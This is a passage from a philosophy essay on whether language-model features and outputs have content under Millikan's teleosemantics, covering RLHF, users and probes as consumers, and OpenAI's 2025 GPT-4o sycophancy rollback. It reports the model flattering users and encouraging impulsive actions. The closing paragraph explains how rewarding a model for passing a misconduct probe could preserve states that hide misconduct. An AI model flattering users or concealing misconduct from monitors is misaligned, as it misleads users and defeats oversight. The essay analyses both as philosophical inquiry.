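In the earlier example, the probabilities of "Austin", "Houston" and "Sacramento" were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the feature's effects on them were 2, 0.5 and −1. If "Austin" gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the sum is 0.525, and training strengthens the feature. If pre-training has already taught the model the answer, the probabilities might instead be 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004. The sum is then only about 0.021, so ratings hardly change a feature that already leads to the approved answer.

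Selection can nevertheless give an old trait a new function by maintaining it. Feathers probably evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth, but flying birds kept their wing feathers partly because the feathers helped them fly. Similarly, if training on other prompts weakened the Texas feature, "Austin" would become less probable, the sum would grow, and training on ratings would strengthen the feature again. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this persistence when they say that states survive fine-tuning because they carry information that matters for success.

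However, a feature that survives RLHF does not necessarily gain a new function from the ratings, since it could survive solely because of the penalty in step 4. That penalty keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original model, which protects the features behind them whether or not raters like the results.

Coelho Mollo and Millière compare two networks that have the same weights and differ only in their history. One went through pre-training and post-training, while the other had only pre-training and reached the same weights by an extraordinary coincidence. They hold that if any states in the first network are connected to the world because of ratings, the same states in the second network lack that connection. They also think that even brief fine-tuning could begin to give functions to a network that got all its weights by chance.

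The Texas feature, by contrast, already has a long history of helping to predict text. If both that history and its history in training on ratings count, its content should explain its success in both. The feature helped with prediction when writers took the state in question to be Texas, and with ratings when raters did. Content about human belief fits both histories with little adjustment, although we still have to specify whose beliefs it concerns.

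Later training could make a more substantial change by altering a feature's consumers. Suppose a feature is active for statements that most people reject, and later layers use it in pre-training to predict a reply such as "That's not true". RLHF could lead other layers to use the same feature to stop the model from making such statements. The feature would respond to the same passages as before, but a new consumer with a different job would use it, and on Millikan's theory the feature could gain a new content. The Texas feature need not have changed in this way, since the layers that used it to predict "Austin" already gave the answer raters wanted.

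## Can human users be the consumers?

A user who asks a chatbot for the capital of Texas may then mail a form there, and the form either reaches the right office or comes back. No layer inside the network can succeed or fail in this way. If the user could be the consumer of the model's states, the model would have a counterpart to the frog's meal, a success that depends on how the world is and not only on what people write or approve of.

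The producer and consumer can be separate individuals, as when a beaver slaps its tail and its neighbours dive. In *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob counts it as a strength of Millikan's framework that it treats signals inside one brain and words between people in the same way. Like any other consumer, a user would have to respond to the representation, depend on its matching something, and have come to work with its producer through selection or learning.

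### Users read words, not features

A user reads the word "Austin" without seeing the Texas feature, and would read the same word if the shortcut from Dallas to Austin had produced it without that feature. What the output is about and what the feature is about are therefore separate questions. A printed timetable is about trains, although no part of the printing press is. Similarly, a chatbot's sentence could be about Texas even if every feature that helped produce it were about text.

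The user fits the role of consumer of the model's words fairly well. A user who relies on the sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas" to send the form to the right office succeeds only if Austin is the capital. It is harder to establish that the user and the model cooperate, because they did not learn language from each other. The user learned English from other people, and the model learned to produce it from text that people wrote for one another. Whether this indirect fit is close enough for cooperation depends on how words get their functions.

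### Why words stay in use

Millikan treats words and grammatical forms as conventions. As Jacob explains, a convention in her sense is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, not because it works better than the alternatives. Any sound could have meant rain, but people keep using "rain" because speakers and hearers both benefit from the usual response to it. A form's stabilising function, in Millikan's terms, is the effect that keeps speakers and hearers using it. For a statement, this is roughly that the hearer comes to believe something true, and for a command, that the hearer complies.

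Statements perform this function through a mapping rule, much as the bee's dance does. "It's raining" corresponds to rain, and a hearer who responds by taking an umbrella benefits only if it is raining. If people said "It's raining" at random, hearers would stop responding and speakers would lose their reason to say it.

Many statements can be false without destroying the convention. Jacob reports an argument by Dan Sperber about the incentives. Speakers gain when hearers trust them, whether or not they are telling the truth. Hearers gain by trusting a truthful speaker, lose by trusting an untruthful one, and are unaffected if they trust nobody. Suppose that a true statement is worth 1 to a hearer who trusts it and a false one costs 3. If a proportion $p$ of statements are true, trusting them pays when

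$$p - 3(1-p) > 0$$

which means that more than 75% of them must be true.

Gloria Origgi and Sperber object that people often understand a statement without believing it. They conclude that its function must be to produce an earlier stage of comprehension, not belief. Jacob suggests that Millikan could reply that a statement nobody believes has failed to perform its function, and that her theory allows for such failures.

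A speaker's purpose may also differ from the function of the words. Jacob compares words to screwdrivers, which people keep making because they turn screws. When someone uses a screwdriver to drive a particular screw, that person's intention gives it the further function of driving that screw. Similarly, a liar who says "It's raining" wants to produce a false belief, but the sentence still has the function of producing a true one.

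### Do a model's words belong to the same family?

Grindrod uses this account to argue that a language model's outputs have their ordinary meanings. On Millikan's theory, a word gets its meaning from its lineage, the history of copying that links it to earlier uses. No particular thought has to accompany the word. Because a model's words come from a vast record of people using words for their usual purposes, they can belong to the same lineage.

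If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace an English sentence, the trail means nothing, because the function of the words plays no part in explaining why they appeared. Grindrod says the same of a simple program that picks each word based only on the previous one. He thinks a large model is different because it has learned in training the factors that lead people to use a word where they do, so the word's function helps explain why the model produces it.

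This boundary is less sharp than Grindrod's examples suggest. The simple program also writes "Texas" after "in" because people did, and they did so because readers would understand it. The function is part of the explanation in both cases, although the large model responds to much more of what made the word useful. Grindrod acknowledges that the function's role differs from its role in human speech and that the matter needs more work. But the lineage is hard to deny, since a model gets its words from people's.

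Grindrod reaches a similar result from Gareth Evans's theory of names. Evans distinguished people who deal with the bearer of a name and can add information about it from people who only receive that information. Everyone alive today is in the second group with respect to Aristotle, and Grindrod puts language models there too. Evans called the two groups "producers" and "consumers", though not in Millikan's sense. A model that is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" in Evans's sense may still have features with no content.

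Grindrod accepts this split because he doubts that the inner states have the kind of content that thoughts have. If he is right about the outputs, the sentence "Austin is the capital of Texas" is about Texas and would be false if the capital moved, regardless of what the Texas feature is about.

### Must someone have meant the words?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, rejects this view. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none.

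Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example concerns a speaker called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window. She takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat the sentence is about, even when her hearers have good reason to interpret it differently. They argue that when a model produces the same sentence, nothing determines which kind of bat it is about.

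One of their reasons for denying that models have such intentions is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. That is true only at the input. After attention, the vector for "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket, though this difference may not amount to an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why chatbots are so useful. They say that readers give the output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat can. The user assumes that "bat" refers to the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant, and may learn something true. On this view the user supplies the meaning, and would be like a forester who learns a tree's age from its rings even though the rings are not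 a message.

Millikan can answer that "bat" belongs to two families of uses, each with its own history of copying. An answer about flying mammals presumably draws on the family that concerns animals. Jacob doubts that such a history is always enough to settle what is meant, even when the speaker is a person. Someone in Paris who says "It is raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago, and the hearer has to consider what the speaker has in mind. If nothing in a conversation with a chatbot settles what an output means, a follower of Millikan may have to accept that its meaning is indeterminate. That would be true of some outputs, but it is no reason to call all of them meaningless.

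### Inherited meaning and new names

A photocopied page means what the original means, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a model's words could inherit meaning in this way, even in sentences nobody has written before. They imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false but meaningful, and it takes its name from one text and its structure from another.

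For language models, Lederman and Mahowald appeal to what they call intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. So the outputs can inherit both the meanings of individual words and whatever binds them into a sentence.

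Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If people had written the same texts in English*, training would have produced the same weights. They conclude that a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. A follower of Millikan can accept that the weights would be the same without accepting that the outputs mean nothing. The words of a model trained on English and those of a model trained on English* would have different histories and so different meanings, like the features of the twin networks trained on English and on a meaningless copy of it.

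Lederman and Mahowald themselves find a harder problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no earlier text had used it for him, so there was no reference to inherit. They consider whose intentions might fix the reference and find a difficulty with each proposal:

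| Whose intentions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers | A model without such training could probably do the task too |
| The model's makers | Another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process might produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | A frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before rain would be speaking English |

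The problem would disappear if the model itself had beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers hold that a system has these whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well enough.

Another possible solution uses Millikan's derived functions, which give content to a bee's dance even if no bee has danced at that angle before. People have an old convention of introducing a name by describing a person and saying what to call them. A new name introduced this way could get its function from the convention. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to the person described in the surrounding text, at least if the description picks out one person.

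Lineage also explains why the frog is not speaking English. Its croak resembles the word "rain" only by coincidence, because it did not come from earlier uses of the word. A listener could still learn about the weather from the croak.

### Can content pass back from the user to the feature?

Even if a user is a consumer of the model's words, that doesn't give the Texas feature any content unless content can pass back along the chain that produced those words. The bee's dance suggests how this might happen.

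Some state in a dancing bee's nervous system makes it dance at one angle and not another. The mechanism that moves the bee's body responds to this state first, and its immediate job is done once the body moves at that angle. If the immediate job of the first consumer settled the content, the state would concern only the dance. Yet it seems to be about where the nectar is. An argument built on Millikan's example can explain why:

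1. The motor mechanism exists because its dances sent other bees to nectar.
2. It did so in the Normal way only when the inner state that drove it matched the nectar's location.
3. So the location of the nectar helps to explain the success of every link in the chain, and the inner state is about that location.

A chatbot has a similar chain. The Texas feature affects later layers, these affect the prediction head, the head's probabilities lead to a word, and a user acts on the word. If users' success had kept this whole chain in existence, the feature's match with the actual state would help explain why each part was kept.

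The argument works only if there is a good reason to look past the first consumer. There is one for bees. Waggling at a certain angle does a bee no good in itself, so an explanation of why the motor mechanism persisted has to include the followers. But in pre-training, a good prediction already counts as success before any user has read anything, so the chain that pre-training preserves ends at the prediction head.

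Content could pass back from users only if what happens to them influenced the weights. In the earlier example, a court has transferred Dallas to Oklahoma that week and hardly anyone knows. A user in Dallas asks where to send a form for the state government, and the chatbot says Austin. The office there sends the form back, and the user marks the answer as bad. If many people did this and the developer trained on their marks, the transfer would affect the model before anyone had written about it. Unlike the raters' opinions about the Great Wall, these marks would depend on a fact that nearly everyone had got wrong.

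### How users' reactions reach a model

Companies do use their customers' reactions, although not always in this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of three routes for ChatGPT:

- **Ratings in the product:** Users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings as one of the rewards in reinforcement learning.
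- **Comparison tests:** Before a release, a small number of users try the new version. The company looks at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they use the product.
- **Release and withdrawal:** The company decides whether to launch a version, keep it or go back to an earlier one.

Ratings in the product come closest to the bee's case because they can change the weights. But users can rate an answer before or after acting on it. A programmer who runs the model's code before rating it reports whether the code worked. Someone who rates an answer right after reading it reports only what they think of it, as a paid rater does. The name of a state capital usually looks right or wrong to the user straight away, so few people are likely to test it before rating it.

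Comparison tests select between whole models. If every candidate contains the Texas feature, the choice between them cannot explain why the feature exists. Similarly, when a buyer chooses between two cars on price, the choice does not explain why both have brakes. The test would select for the feature only if some candidate lacked it and did worse as a result.

Withdrawals are also limited by how new versions are made. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model. If the next version starts from the same base, it inherits none of the weight changes that made the previous version popular. The developers may still apply what they learned about which methods work, but then the users' success has shaped the developers' choices more than it has shaped the network's parts.

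Users' success can also affect models more slowly, through the text that people publish. Ruyant points out in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that generated text can become a real email, dissertation or computer program when a person adopts it. Developers sometimes deliberately train new models on generated text. Suppose programmers publish the generated programs that work and delete the ones that fail. A later model then learns to predict the programs that worked, so users' success has helped determine what it learns. This filter is weaker for statements about cities, because people can publish a false statement without ever finding out that it is false.

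### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI learned that what users approve of can be far from what is good for them. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Developers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as pursuing human approval with answers that look better without being better.

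The update included several changes, among them a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A simple calculation shows how a useful extra reward could do this. Suppose that the main reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the totals are

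$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.6w = 0.8 - 0.2w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The honest answer scores higher overall when $w$ is below 0.4. Above that, the flattering answer does, even though the main reward is still higher for the honest one.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

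This is good evidence that users can approve of answers that don't help them succeed. If a user asks about a poor business plan and the model praises it, the user may be pleased with the answer long before the business fails. If training strengthened a mechanism for producing such praise, the mechanism's success depended on what the user wanted to hear rather than on the quality of the plan.

The withdrawal came within days, before most people could have discovered how their decisions had turned out, so it does not restore the link with success in the world. OpenAI acted on early usage, feedback and its own judgement of how the model ought to behave. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could tie the reward more closely to users' success, because people may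 become less satisfied with a flattering model whose advice goes badly. But a comfortable false belief that never caused trouble would still satisfy them as much as a true one.

Users' success can therefore, in principle, help determine what a feature represents. This is most likely where people act on an answer before they judge it, as they plausibly do in programming. The evidence for the Texas feature is weak, because training to predict text probably formed it and few users are likely to have tested what it contributed.

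### Functions that come from the makers

The makers of a chatbot might give its states content about the world more directly, by building it to produce true statements. A thermostat's display can represent the temperature correctly, although the thermostat has no intentions, because its designers built it for that purpose. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, argues that ChatGPT's outputs can be true or false for the same reason. He says that ChatGPT has, in Millikan's terms, a proper function that its designers intended, which is to produce true sentences relevant to users' questions.

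Wheeler describes a bank's automatic message to "Samuel", sent to an email account that a father and son of that name share. Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but the message refers to one of them because of the purposes people set up the system for. By contrast, an exact copy of ChatGPT that came together by accident would not state any truths, since nobody would have designed it to.

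Ruyant also looks to the makers and draws almost the opposite conclusion. He holds that what a model represents depends on the norms for using it properly, so a map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even when someone tries to navigate Brussels with it. He argues that a language model represents a class of *appropriate text*, which its makers define by selecting the training data and fine-tuning the model. A conversation with a chatbot is then a kind of fiction, in which the user imagines what an appropriate reply would be. Users who take the replies as direct statements about the world are misusing the model.

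Ruyant gives three main reasons: developers train these systems on text, they call them models of language, and the tokens are often only pieces of words, which do not stand for pieces of the world. The last reason is weak, because the word "Austin" refers to the city even though its letters do not stand for parts of it. The other two apply better to a model that has only been pre-trained than to a finished chatbot. OpenAI says that when it designs rewards, it considers whether answers are correct, whether they are helpful, and whether users like them. So for ChatGPT, the developer's purposes support Wheeler more than Ruyant, although truth is only one of those purposes.

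Content that comes from a designer's purpose is derived, in the sense that it depends on people whose thoughts already have content. A thermometer is about temperature because people wanted to know the temperature, whereas nobody had to intend anything for a bee's dance to be about nectar. Derived content can still be correct or mistaken, as a faulty thermometer shows. (Derived *proper functions*, like that of the chameleon's skin pattern, do not depend on anyone's intentions.)

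It is less clear that the makers' purposes apply to the Texas feature. The designer of a thermostat chooses a sensor because it responds to temperature, but nobody chose the Texas feature. The developers chose a training procedure that they hoped would lead to accurate answers, and that procedure produced the feature. The feature might therefore have the derived function of contributing to accurate answers.

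But a procedure can preserve parts for effects that its designers did not want. In the GPT-4o update, the company wanted honest advice, but its rewards favoured flattery. Under Millikan's rule, success depends on what training actually rewarded, so a feature that training strengthened because it led to flattering answers succeeded, even though it failed by the designers' standard.

Lederman and Mahowald's example of two teams raises a similar difficulty. If one team wants a chatbot and the other wants only to measure the probability of sentences, the same training could give both teams models with identical weights. If design alone fixed the content, the Texas feature would be about Texas for the first team and about text for the second. That is acceptable for derived content, since a stone can be a doorstop in one house and an ornament in another. But this content would reflect the teams'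 purposes rather than what made the feature useful during training.

### Can a probe be a consumer?

Researchers can read a model's features directly, without waiting for its output, by inspecting them or training a probe. A probe that predicts a city's latitude responds to the model's states, and it succeeds only if those states correspond systematically to latitude.

A probe still fails Millikan's condition on cooperation. In the usual experiment the model's weights are fixed before the probe exists, so training fits the probe to the model and not the reverse. A wolf that learned to find beavers by listening for tail slaps would be in the same position. It would benefit from the slaps, but helping wolves is not why beavers slap their tails. The content of the slaps would still be danger, not a meal for the wolf. A person who looks at the Texas feature on a screen is also in the wolf's position,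 however much that person learns from it.

Ruyant discusses a different theory of representation, on which a structure inside a model potentially represents whatever it resembles and actually represents it once someone uses the resemblance. On that theory, a researcher who used a model's states as a map could make them represent places, but Ruyant points out that ordinary users do not use a model this way. On Millikan's theory, using the states as a map would give the researcher information without giving the states new content. However, the probe's output of 30 degrees north for a city can be derived content about the city, because researchers build the probe to inform them.

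Developers could turn a probe into a consumer by using its results to train the model. For example, they could reward the model whenever a monitoring probe correctly reads from its internal activity which state a question concerns. Training would then strengthen features partly because the probe could use them, and the model and the probe would come to fit each other. What the features represented to the probe would depend on what counted as a correct reading. If the developers checked the readings against human-written labels, content about what people believe would again explain the probe's success at least as well as content about the world.

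If a model were rewarded whenever a probe that monitors for misconduct found nothing wrong, training might preserve internal states that hid misconduct. Those states would exist partly because of their effect on the probe, but that effect would be to make the probe fail. They would be more like the chameleon's skin pattern, which exists because of its effect on predators' eyes but is not a message to predators.
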